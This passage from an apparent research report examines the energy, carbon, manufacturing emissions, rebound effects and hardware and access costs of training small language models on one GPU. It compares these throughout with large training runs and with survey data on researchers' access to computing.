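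Workstation cards can be a good compromise between performance and energy use. In the first version of the cramming experiment, the model trained on the A4000, a workstation card, averaged 78.1 on GLUE, and the one trained on the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, averaged 78.3. NVIDIA rates the A4000 at 140 watts and the 2080 Ti at 250, so the A4000 came within 0.2 points with a little over half the electricity.

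A newer or faster chip saves energy only if the work keeps it busy. Zschache and Hartwig measured how much electricity trained language models used to classify public comments on three types of data-centre GPU. The H100 was more efficient than the older V100 and the smaller A30 only for models that wrote out long reasoning before answering. For models that produced a single token, the older or smaller cards used less energy. Adding GPUs made the task faster but never reduced its electricity use. Training keeps a GPU busy much more easily than running a model does, but a very small model can still leave a very fast chip underused and waste energy.

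Newer chips also do more arithmetic per joule. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that peak speed at 16-bit precision has doubled every 1.43 years, while power draw has taken about 15 years to double. These rates imply that arithmetic per joule doubles about every 1.6 years, so a card bought five years ago would do about a ninth as much arithmetic per joule as a new one. But memory speed has doubled only about every 3.3 years, and much of training is limited by memory, so the real gain is smaller.

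Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 in 2020 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about a tenth less than training Olmo 3 32B. By the 6-FLOP rule, the Olmo run required nearly four times as much arithmetic. This suggests that data-centre training became about three times as energy-efficient between the two runs, though the comparison is loose because the two totals count overhead differently.

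Choosing a more efficient card saves little energy in a small run. Moving Li's first 10 billion tokens to a chip that used half the energy would save about 26 kilowatt-hours, while the same improvement in the Olmo run would save about 700 megawatt-hours.

### The effect of the local grid

The grid in Texas that powered the Olmo runs emits 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour. *Generate the Forest before the Trees* (2025), a paper on a climate model that accounts for its own computing, uses a figure of 0.73 kg per kilowatt-hour. At the higher rate, Li's run would emit 38 kg instead of 17 kg, and a day of cramming on an A6000 would emit 11 kg instead of 5 kg.

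Data centre overhead matters less. The climate paper uses a PUE of 1.3 and the music separation paper uses 1.5, while the Iowa data centre where the Allen Institute trained a larger model averaged 1.12. Going from the lowest of these figures to the highest raises a run's total energy use by about a third.

A training run can use more electricity than another and still emit less carbon if its electricity is cleaner. The Allen Institute trained an early version of its 7-billion-parameter model twice, on different clusters. Morrison and colleagues list 149 megawatt-hours and no emissions for the run on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs entirely on hydroelectric power, and 114 megawatt-hours and 70 tonnes of emissions for the other run. The zero counts only emissions from operation, not those from building the dams and the computers.

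Energy and carbon need separate figures because the same run emits different amounts on different grids. A company building a data centre can choose its grid, but a lone researcher usually cannot without renting a GPU elsewhere. The choice also matters much more at the company's scale. On the grid that emits 0.73 kg per kilowatt-hour, pretraining Olmo 3 32B would have emitted about 1,040 tonnes, 570 more than it did, while the same change would add about 21 kg to Li's run.

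A somewhat larger run on a very clean grid can emit less than a small run on a dirtier one. The 150-million-parameter model used 4.2 megawatt-hours, including server overhead. On a grid that emits 0.004 kg per kilowatt-hour, it would emit as much as Li's run does on the Texas grid. No grid could offset the difference for a frontier run, which uses millions of times as much electricity.

### Everyday comparisons

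Morrison and colleagues use a US Environmental Protection Agency calculator to convert emissions into the electricity use of American homes, at about 5 tonnes per home per year. At that rate, the runs in the first table compare as follows.

| Run | Emissions equal to one US home's electricity for |
|---|---|
| Crammed encoder, A6000 | about 9 hours |
| Li's decoder, first 10 billion tokens | a little over a day |
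| Puro-2B, best version | nearly 2 years |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 20 years |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 94 years |

Li's run, including overhead, used as much electricity as a 2-kilowatt electric heater does in 26 hours. A day of cramming uses as much as the heater does in about seven hours. Emissions from pretraining Olmo 3 32B were about eight times the lifetime emissions of the average car in the "five cars" comparison.

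Power stations also consume water. The data centre in Texas recycles its cooling water, so Morrison and colleagues count only the 1.29 litres that power generation consumes per kilowatt-hour. That makes about 68 litres for Li's run and 1.8 million litres for the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B.

### Energy per unit of capability

Comparing the total energy of two training runs always favours the smaller one, because it leaves out how well the resulting models perform. Li ran OLMo-1B, a model from the Allen Institute with 1 billion parameters, on the same six tests as L20-Edu-135M, so the two can be compared on both energy and scores.

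Li's full pretraining covered 13 billion tokens. The last 3 billion came in longer passages, which the card processes more slowly, and would have taken at least another 24 hours. Including overhead, the full pretraining used at least 70 kilowatt-hours. OLMo-1B used about 52 megawatt-hours, roughly 700 times as much. OLMo-1B averaged 56.8% on the six tests and Li's model averaged 41.5%, while guessing would average about 29%. OLMo-1B therefore scored a little over twice as many points above guessing as Li's model did.

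Li's model used about 6 kilowatt-hours for each point above guessing, and OLMo-1B used about 1,900. This roughly 300-fold difference is a misleading measure of efficiency because the first points take little energy for any model and each later one takes more, so a short run will always do well. Repeating the small run 300 times would not produce a model as good as OLMo-1B. Li gives the same warning about dividing scores by tokens.

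A more useful comparison is the electricity needed to reach a given score. Luo and colleagues evaluated Puro-2B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute, on the same 15 tests, where Puro-2B averaged 57.8% and OLMoE 48.7%. Including server overhead, training took about 27 megawatt-hours for Puro-2B and about 94 for OLMoE. The comparison is inexact because OLMoE's energy figure is for its first release and its score is for a later update. Even so, Puro-2B's newer recipe produced a higher-scoring model with less than a third of the electricity, on chips that do far less arithmetic per joule.

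Some of that improvement came from changes that Luo and colleagues measured separately. They estimate that 8-bit arithmetic cut the GPU-hours needed to reach the same quality by about 25%. At the card's rated power, that saved about 4.4 megawatt-hours, or more than 170 times what Li's card used for its first 10 billion tokens. The MuonH optimizer reduced the arithmetic needed by a further 16% in smaller test runs. Neither change requires a large cluster, so someone with one recent card could use both.

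Using more electricity still produces a better model, but each further improvement takes more electricity than the last. The lower-energy version of Puro-2B averaged 55.5% and used about 17 megawatt-hours. The best version used 58% more electricity and scored 2.3 points higher, though part of that gain came from the order of its training text.

The cramming experiment shows the same pattern at a much smaller scale. Geiping and Goldstein's longer run used 16 times as much computing. The cards used about 115 kilowatt-hours instead of 7, and the GLUE score rose by at most 2 points. Their revised recipe gained nearly as much with no extra electricity in the final run, though the experiments that led to it used some.

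## Experiments, manufacture, use and rebound effects beyond the final run

Li's 53 kilowatt-hours and Puro-2B's 27 megawatt-hours cover only the training run that produced the released model. They leave out both projects' trial runs, the manufacture of the GPUs and the electricity used to run the finished models. Cheap training may also lead people to train models they would not otherwise have trained. Sceptics expect these sources to account for most of the footprint.

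### The experiments behind the final run

In *Green AI*, Schwartz and colleagues described the cost of a research result with a formula:

cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of examples in the training data, H is the number of experiments, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually publish E × D and leave out H. Li's figure of 8 exaFLOP also leaves out H.

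Trial runs are often shorter or smaller than the final run, so counting them exaggerates how much computing they used. A more useful measure is a project's total computing divided by the computing of its final runs. A ratio of 1 would mean that the project used no computing beyond its final runs.

For the Allen Institute's models of up to 13 billion parameters, Morrison and colleagues (2025) recorded 813 development runs. These used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, which is half the 913 megawatt-hours used by the final runs and a third of the total. The follow-up paper on Olmo 3 gives development's share for these earlier models as about 50% of total compute, which is too high even in GPU-hours, where the share was 41%.

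Morrison and colleagues (2026) found that development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for Olmo 3. That share varied between stages, as the table shows. Mid-training is a short phase of training on selected text after pretraining, and preference optimisation trains the model towards the better of two answers.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
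| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

The whole project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, including the electricity for generating synthetic training text, while the final runs used 1.95. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in development's share to the number of stages. A project that only pretrains a model has one main cycle of experiments, whereas Olmo 3 had at least six. The number of stages explains only part of the rise, because development's share for pretraining alone was also much higher than in the earlier project. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up 10 to 23% of research computing at three large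 AI companies.

### How many experiments a small project needs

Few people who train a model on one GPU publish a count of their trial runs, but several other NLP projects have published enough to allow an estimate.

| Project | Total computing divided by final runs |
|---|---|
| Allen Institute models up to 13 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| Allen Institute models below 1 billion parameters | 2.1 |
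| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 |
| Izsak and colleagues' encoder | at least 14 |
| Strubell and colleagues' grammar model | about 2,000 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because they are based on electricity for the first two rows, emissions for BLOOM and computing time for the last three rows. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes 37% of the project's emissions to the final training run. The ratio for Izsak and colleagues assumes that each of their 108 combinations of settings ran for the minimum of 3 hours, so the true ratio is higher.

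The two projects with the smallest final runs have by far the highest ratios. Researchers can repeat a day-long run dozens of times, but nobody does that with one that takes a million GPU-hours. A final-run figure may therefore understate a small project's footprint by a larger factor than it does a large project's. The evidence is limited, and the Allen Institute's small models don't fit the pattern.

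Using a single card also limits a project's energy use. A card like Li's could complete about 120 runs of 72 hours in a year. With server overhead and cooling, it would use about 6.4 megawatt-hours and emit about 2.1 tonnes on the Texas grid, as much as an average US home's electricity use emits in five months. Developing Olmo 3 took as much electricity as about 1,900 such cards would use in a year. A project with Strubell's ratio of 2,000 would take Li's card more than 16 years.

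Most people who train at home stay far below this limit because they have to set up each experiment themselves. Morrison and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research tools, which use language models to try one training recipe after another, could further increase the computing used in development. Someone with one card could use such tools to run experiments when the card would otherwise be idle.

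The computing for a small research project can also produce few emissions compared with the rest of a researcher's work. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, reports 60 kilograms of CO2 equivalent for its tracked experiments and about 12,090 kilograms for the related travel. The 60 kilograms may be too low. The thesis estimates only 7 kilograms for one set of experiments that took 735 hours on a V100. At the card's rated power of 300 watts, those experiments would have used 220 kilowatt-hours, so the estimate is plausible only if the electricity was very clean or the card was mostly idle. Even if the true total were ten times as high, it would be about 5% of the emissions from travel.

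### Making the hardware

Embodied emissions are the emissions from making the hardware, spread over its working life. Morrison and colleagues (2025) assumed 463 kilograms for each GPU and a life of four years. If the GPU runs continuously, that comes to 0.013 kilograms an hour, about a twentieth of the 0.24 kilograms an hour that Li's run emitted through electricity on the Texas grid.

A card at home or in a small laboratory is rarely so busy. If it works 5% of the time, or about eight hours a week, the same 463 kilograms come to 0.26 kilograms per working hour, slightly more than the emissions from the electricity.

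This calculation depends on a rough figure, 463 kilograms, from *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023). The researchers had no manufacturer's data for the GPUs. They took 2,500 kilograms for a similar server and added 150 kilograms, which they described as a lower bound, for each of its eight GPUs. Dividing the total by eight gives 463 kilograms per GPU, two thirds of which comes from the server. Someone who puts a card into a computer they already own adds only the emissions from making the card.

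Better figures for the cards have since appeared. NVIDIA now publishes a footprint for a board carrying eight H100s, which works out at 164 kilograms per card. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates 225 kilograms, based on chip size, memory capacity and a fixed allowance for other parts. It also lists estimates for older and smaller cards from a study for ADEME, the French environment agency. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives 2,056 kilograms for a whole server with four H100s.

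| Hardware | Emissions from manufacture | Per hour, always busy | Per working hour, 5% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 with its share of a server (Lucie 7B assessment) | 514 kg | 15 g | 290 g |
| GPU with its share of a server (Morrison and colleagues, 2025) | 463 kg | 13 g | 260 g |
| H100 card alone (Morand and colleagues) | 225 kg | 6 g | 130 g |
| H100 card alone (NVIDIA) | 164 kg | 5 g | 94 g |
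| Titan RTX (ADEME) | 123 kg | 4 g | 70 g |
| GTX 1080 Ti gaming card (ADEME) | 73 kg | 2 g | 42 g |

The older figure is therefore reasonable for a data centre but several times too high for a card added to an existing desktop. If a gaming card like the GTX 1080 Ti is in use 5% of the time, making it adds 42 grams to each working hour, compared with 240 grams from electricity for Li's card in Texas. Electricity for Li's card would also come to about 42 grams an hour on a grid as clean as the French one that powered BLOOM's training, which emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour.

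The newer figures are uncertain too. Morand and colleagues' total for the H100 is within about a third of NVIDIA's, but they attribute 176 kilograms to the memory, compared with NVIDIA's 68, and 16 to the chip itself, compared with about 42. The totals are close partly because these differences offset each other. Morand and colleagues could not estimate the B200 because NVIDIA has not published the size of its chips.

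They found that the emissions from making one workstation card rose from around 50 kilograms to around 200 over the past decade. A new card may still reduce total emissions if it saves enough electricity. On the Texas grid, a card that used half as much electricity as Li's card for the same work would save about 0.12 kilograms for every hour Li's card would have run. If making the new card emitted 123 kilograms, it would have to replace about 1,000 of those hours to make up for its manufacture, which would take more than two years at 5% use.

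Buying second-hand GPUs can avoid most manufacturing emissions. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system built from V100s that had spent three years in data centres. In one of its two calculations, the reused cards add no manufacturing emissions because these are all attributed to the first owner's use. The other spreads those emissions over the second period of use. Counting no manufacturing emissions is fair if the cards would otherwise have gone to waste, but less so if the sale helped pay for new ones.

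For large clusters, manufacturing's share of emissions depends mainly on the grid. *Green500* (2026) estimates manufacturing emissions of 23 grams per GPU-hour for a cluster of H100s, including its network, storage and spare parts and assuming six years of constant use. Electricity emits between 40 and 500 grams per GPU-hour, so manufacturing adds about 5 to 60% to the emissions from electricity.

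### Training a model and using it

To compare training with use, one must know how much energy a single query takes. Morrison and colleagues (2025) measured this by sending 2,400 chat prompts to models running on one H100 GPU, with answers of about 200 tokens. The Allen Institute's 1-billion-parameter model used about 0.07 watt-hours per answer when requests arrived at one a second. It used about a fortieth as much per answer when all the requests arrived at once, because the GPU could process many together.

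At the slower rate, it would take 441 million queries for emissions from using the model to match those from training it, or 18 billion if all the requests came in large batches. These figures count only the electricity the GPU uses to answer queries and leave out the rest of the server.

At 0.07 watt-hours per answer, Li's model would have to answer about 370,000 queries to match the 25 kilowatt-hours the card used in its 72-hour run. The per-answer figure comes from a larger model, but size matters little when the card is idle most of the time. At one request a second, a model with 7 billion parameters used only about twice as much energy as the one with 1 billion.

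A researcher who sends a model 100 queries a day would need about ten years to reach 370,000. Many experimental models answer a few thousand test questions and never run again, so nearly all of their footprint comes from training and development. ChatGPT, by contrast, receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited by Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. At that rate, a service would pass 441 million queries in a little over four hours. The sceptics' point that most energy goes into use holds for companies with many customers but not for a model trained for one experiment.

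Keeping a model ready for occasional questions can also waste electricity. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat ran BLOOM on 16 GPUs for about 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kilowatt-hours, or about 4 watt-hours per request. Keeping the model in memory used roughly three quarters of this. A small model on a personal computer avoids the problem if its owner shuts it down between uses.

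A small model can also save electricity by doing work that a large one would otherwise do. Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026), in *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of up to 250 million parameters for six tasks. A model with 14 million parameters classified Yelp reviews as favourable or not with 95% accuracy, compared with 94% for Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and 84% for DeepSeek R1 (671 billion). The small models did much worse at writing code, where the best solved 12.8% of the problems and DeepSeek R1 solved 65.9%.

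Garg and colleagues report emissions savings of up to 13,000 times per query, but this figure is too uncertain to rely on. They estimated the large models' emissions by scaling an estimate for GPT-3 in proportion to size, rather than measuring them. Their measurements of the small models are also erratic, since the results for two models with 66 million and 82 million parameters differ almost 90-fold on the same task.

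A small model can still save energy overall. If a large model uses half a watt-hour per query and a small one almost nothing, the savings would offset Li's 53 kilowatt-hours after 106,000 queries, which a firm sorting 1,000 reviews a day would reach in three and a half months. This holds only if the small model does the task well and the firm would otherwise have used the large one.

### The rebound argument

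A rebound effect is a rise in total use caused by a fall in the cost of each use. The idea goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes the general rule from Jevons's book, that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

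If a new recipe halves the electricity per training run and people train one and a half times as many models, the rebound cancels half of the saving. If they train more than twice as many, total electricity use rises, which is Jevons' paradox. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires better efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy considerably more when the price falls.

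Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that because of rebound effects, efficiency alone will not reduce AI's environmental harm. They describe direct effects, such as people computing more when computing gets cheaper, and indirect ones, such as people replacing a working phone to get new AI features. They note that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though the chips had become more efficient. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) similarly reports that the energy used for a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot fell 33-fold in a year, while Google warned that rising energy demand might make it harder to cut emissions.

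These examples show efficiency and total use rising together, but not that one caused the other. Demand for GPUs also rose because AI models became far more capable and companies were competing to build them. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford accept that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies how new technology spreads. They also note that forecasts of runaway electricity use during the internet boom around 2000 proved wrong because data centres became much more efficient.

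Whether single-GPU training increases total energy use depends on what people would have done without it. Most of the projects in the earlier sections probably did add to the total. Without a cheap recipe, the developer of Lyra-326M is unlikely to have rented a cluster, and Geiping and Goldstein could have downloaded BERT. Cheap training is meant to let more people do research, so some rebound is a sign that it is working.

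Small runs can also replace large ones, particularly in laboratories that train both. Developers often train small models to predict how a larger one will perform, then discard them. The Allen Institute's models below 1 billion parameters used about 36 megawatt-hours, including trial runs, and its largest final run, with 13 billion parameters, used 230. If the small models prevented about a sixth of one wasted run of that size, they saved as much electricity as they used. Morrison and colleagues (2025) do not say how many large runs the small models prevented.

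A larger risk is that efficient recipes will help big laboratories do more training. Emissions from the Allen Institute's projects rose from 493 tonnes for the earlier models to 4,251 for Olmo 3. The later total includes server electricity that the earlier one left out, and without it the rise is about fivefold. Morrison and colleagues (2026) attribute the increase to larger models and a more complex process. If a laboratory with a fixed budget spends the savings from a cheaper recipe on more experiments, the recipe saves no electricity.

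### Adding up many small runs

Raza and colleagues argue that open models have a similar problem, because thousands of small adaptations can together use more computing than the original training. Their example is Llama 3, which took 7.7 million GPU-hours to train and has 146 documented derivatives that took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours each. They say the derivatives add between half and three times the original computing. But even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 derivatives would use 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the original. Adding half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be many undocumented derivatives, but the example does not establish this.

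The same calculation works for training from scratch, assuming 100,000 people each complete a run like Li's. The table compares their electricity use with some much larger totals, all including overhead.

| Activity | Electricity |
|---|---|
| 100,000 runs like Li's | 5.3 GWh |
| The same, with trial runs equal to ten more runs each | 58 GWh |
| Developing Olmo 3 | 12.3 GWh |
| A 90-day run on 100,000 chips | about 290 GWh |
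| All data centres in 2024 | 415,000 GWh |

Without trial runs, the 100,000 people together would use less than half as much energy as the developers of the Olmo 3 family of open models. With ten runs' worth of trials each, they would use nearly five times as much as Olmo 3, but only a fifth as much as the assumed frontier run. With its own trials included, the frontier project would use about 1,260 gigawatt-hours if the final run made up 23% of its computing, the top of the range for large companies. Electricity use by all data centres, which Raza and colleagues take from the International Energy Agency, is thousands of times larger than any of the totals for small runs.

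Raza and colleagues respond to such arguments that a fast-growing use should not be ignored just because its share is small today. They propose that developers publish each model's hardware, training time, location and parent model, and that sites such as Hugging Face add up the results. Reporting would be voluntary and rough estimates would be enough, to avoid burdening small teams. These records would also show how many people train models from scratch, which can only be guessed at now.

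Making the graphics cards could emit more than powering the runs. On the Texas grid, the 100,000 runs would emit about 1,750 tonnes. If everyone bought a new card just for the run, making the cards would emit between 7,300 and 12,300 tonnes, based on ADEME's figures for the GTX 1080 Ti and the Titan RTX. People who already own a suitable card for games or other work would add almost none of these manufacturing emissions.

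## Who has the hardware, the data and the skills

For someone who already owns a suitable graphics card, the electricity for a run like Li's costs about €10 at the rate Lyra's developer paid. A card, good training text and the skill to use them cost much more, and access to all three is very unequal.

### What researchers already have

Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, surveyed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society in NLP, with 19 questions. They ran the survey for 17 days in July 2021 and also advertised it on Twitter. They received 312 replies, 38.5% of them from students and about a quarter from industry.

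Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight, the number Izsak and colleagues used to train their encoder. The least equipped 87.8% had 9.7% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey, while the fifteen people with more than 100 each had 85.6%. Cramming needs only one GPU, so these figures reflect a gap in large-scale training more than a lack of any hardware.

In a survey by Lee and colleagues, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects in the previous year because they lacked computing power. About a third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results, and students had the most trouble. There was no statistically significant gap between industry and academia in the number of GPUs, though a few people, mostly at big companies, had the most. Lee and colleagues did not ask which GPUs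 people had, so a gaming card counted the same as a data-centre card.

Limited hardware also caused problems in peer review. In the previous three years, 30.1% of respondents had received requests from reviewers for experiments they could not afford, usually more than once, and 65.9% said the criticism was not justified. Authors have an obvious interest in that answer, but 83.7% of all respondents, including many who had never received such a request, wanted reviewers to explain what evidence an extra experiment would add. Three quarters said that smaller versions of released models would help their work.

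The survey received no replies from Africa, and it could not reach people who had left the field or never entered it. Lee and colleagues call their results indicative rather than representative. The answers are also five years old.

Khandelwal and colleagues ran a smaller, more detailed survey in April 2024, reaching 50 academics at 35 institutions through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. About 60% were PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use four for weeks. Only 10% could use H100s. About 85% had no budget for renting computers, and two thirds rated their access at 3 out of 5 or lower.

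Most respondents used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters. Only a minority therefore pretrained models, even among people with four GPUs. Some of the others may not have needed to, though Khandelwal and colleagues believe most would run more expensive experiments if they could.

Respondents' access to hardware depended heavily on where they worked. One said that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, while another expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s. That was good equipment for single-GPU training, and the professor did not have to wait in a queue, as people at some institutions did for two to three days.

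The newest survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers 229 first authors of 312 papers on foundation models, which are large pretrained models that others adapt. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and roughly half or more used one to four. Pretraining studies used significantly more. The typical hardware per project changed little between 2022 and 2024, even as models grew.

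Hao and colleagues surveyed only people who had finished a paper and put it online, so their results show how much hardware was enough for successful projects and miss those that failed for lack of it. Published papers are also a poor guide to the hardware researchers use. Only 16.5% of the papers they collected gave the number of GPUs used. Where they could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments left out of the paper.

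In all the surveys, many academics can use at least a few GPUs, but most respondents were at research universities. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities run a computing cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Even where a cluster exists, a student may not be able to use it. Ten of the 87 German clusters serve only particular research groups, and twelve require outsiders to submit a proposal for peer review.

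The pattern is similar in the United States. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. University clusters are also falling further behind industry. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 50 leading universities and estimated that their clusters grow by about 18% a year, compared with 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's computing capacity to that of universities grows by about half every year. A cheap single-GPU recipe would most help students and staff at institutions without a cluster, the people the surveys cover least.

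### Whether computing is the main obstacle

Many sceptics doubt that hardware is the main constraint on most researchers. The best evidence for their view comes from a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The team compiled about 31,000 email addresses of people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or worked in AI jobs. In mid-2022 they received 410 complete and 123 partial replies, and two thirds of the complete replies came from academia.

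Among respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of the project that had contributed most to their field. 52% said the same of large amounts of computing, and 51% of unique data. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing.

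Almost any researcher would credit skill for a successful project, so those answers alone do not show that talent is scarce. The reasons people changed their plans are better evidence. Over the previous two years, respondents had turned down or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked computing. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing, and revisions due to a shortage of researchers were about as common.

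This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that more than half had been unable to run an important experiment. Researchers often run short of computing, and they run short of people and data at least as often.

The CSET survey was limited to the United States and received about one reply for every 58 addresses on its list. Everyone on the list had already published in a leading venue or found an AI job, so the results are weak evidence about people who have no GPU. The replies also predate ChatGPT. Researchers also adapt their projects to the computing power they have. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and someone who does this would report few problems with computing power however little they had.

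People who already used the most computing worried most about getting enough of it in future, and heavy users in academia worried more than any other group. CSET warns in its summary that giving out large-scale computing could widen existing inequalities because heavy users would be the readiest to claim it. Low-cost single-GPU recipes carry less of this risk, but this evidence suggests they would not solve the other problems most researchers face.

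### The price of a card in late 2026

In September 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues priced a desktop computer for single-GPU training at $1,020 without the GPU. A second-hand RTX 3090 added $1,300, bringing the total to about $2,300.

New cards have since become much more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the cheapest card in stock in ten countries and found that prices had risen 35% in three months. In the United States, the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 in September to $420 in October, 68% above its recommended price. TechSpot calls that jump unusual. The average across the ten countries was 41% above the recommended price. Leong's *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (2026) reported in early November that NVIDIA was expected to add as much as $500 to the price of some cards.

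Recently reported prices for the RTX 5090, the card used to train Puro-2B, range from $5,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*) to $9,000 (TechRadar, *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000*). Even $5,000 is two and a half times the launch price.

Tom's Hardware links the high prices to the rising cost of video memory, which is in short supply because of large AI data centres. Matsuoka (2026) explains in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that the three main manufacturers have moved most of their production to memory for AI chips and servers. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. New factories will not add much supply until 2027 or 2028, and the head of one manufacturer has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. The boom in large models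 is therefore raising the cost of training small models at home.

Renting a GPU avoids the purchase price. Luo and colleagues based their costs on 31 cents an hour for an RTX 5090, and Vergnes paid about $2.90 an hour for each B200. A day on an H100 is enough to train nanochat's GPT-2-level model and costs about $72 at roughly $3 an hour. Electricity is a small cost by comparison. The electricity to run a card like Li's all year, along with the rest of the computer and its cooling, would cost around €1,200 at the Serbian rate.

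### The same card in a richer and a poorer country

The table compares these prices with GDP per person, which the World Bank put at about $86,000 in the United States and $2,200 in Kenya in 2024. It uses US prices for both countries, though shipping and import taxes often make hardware more expensive in poorer countries.

| Purchase | Price | Average US output per person | Average Kenyan output per person |
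|---|---|---|---|
| One day on a rented H100 | $72 | 7 hours | 12 days |
| RTX 5050, added to an existing desktop | $420 | 2 days | 10 weeks |
| RTX 5050 and a new desktop at 2024 prices | $1,440 | 6 days | 8 months |
| RTX 5090, lowest price | $5,000 | 3 weeks | 2 years and 3 months |
| RTX 5090, highest price | $9,000 | 5 weeks | 4 years |

The RTX 5050 has 8 GB of memory, as much as the card that trained Lyra-326M. It is a minor purchase for an American, but in Kenya it costs more than two months of average output. University researchers earn more than the average in both countries, and a laboratory can share a card, so the table overstates the burden on an institution. Renting by the day is the only option in the table that costs less than a month of average output in Kenya.

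Even in rich countries, someone has to fund the hardware. Allen and Taufer found that the median research-intensive US university spent $14.9 million on computing research in 2024, while the median in states that receive little federal research money was $6.1 million. A $5,000 GPU is less than a thousandth of either sum. But students don't control their university's whole research budget, and the National Science Foundation, the main public funder, approved only 19% of proposals in 2025, down from 26% the year before.

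Lee and colleagues had no respondents in Africa. The most specific figures for the continent come from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024). Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists. Among 11,000 people on Zindi, 1% had GPUs at their workplace and another 4% paid for cloud GPUs. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with limited GPU time.

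Tsado and Lee were asking donors to pay for GPUs in Africa, and one of their comparisons looks too pessimistic. They estimate that the $1,000 a month most cloud users on the network can afford buys about two hours a day on an A100, or more than $16 an hour. At the rate Vergnes paid, it would buy 11 hours a day on a much faster B200. If African researchers do pay the higher rate, cheaper rental would help them more than a better training recipe. Free Colab time could be enough for the very small models that Gross and colleagues study, but a run of several days needs a GPU that stays available.

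A GPU at home also needs a steady electricity supply. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), while North Africa and Kenya have fairly stable grids. A training program can save its progress and resume, so a power cut erases only the work done since the last save, but frequent cuts could make a week's run take considerably longer.

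### Text chosen or written by larger models

Many small-model recipes depend on much larger models for their training text. SmolLM-135M, for example, was trained mostly on FineWeb-Edu and a later version of Cosmopedia, two free datasets from Hugging Face.

To make FineWeb-Edu in 2024, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, grade nearly half a million web pages for their educational value. It then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades and ran it over 15 trillion tokens of English web text, keeping 1.3 trillion. The classifier alone took about 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, more than 80 times as many as Li's first phase, and an H100 is much faster than the card Li used. Mixtral, a large open-weight model from the French company Mistral, took more than 10,000 GPU-hours to write 25 billion tokens of textbooks, articles and stories for Cosmopedia.

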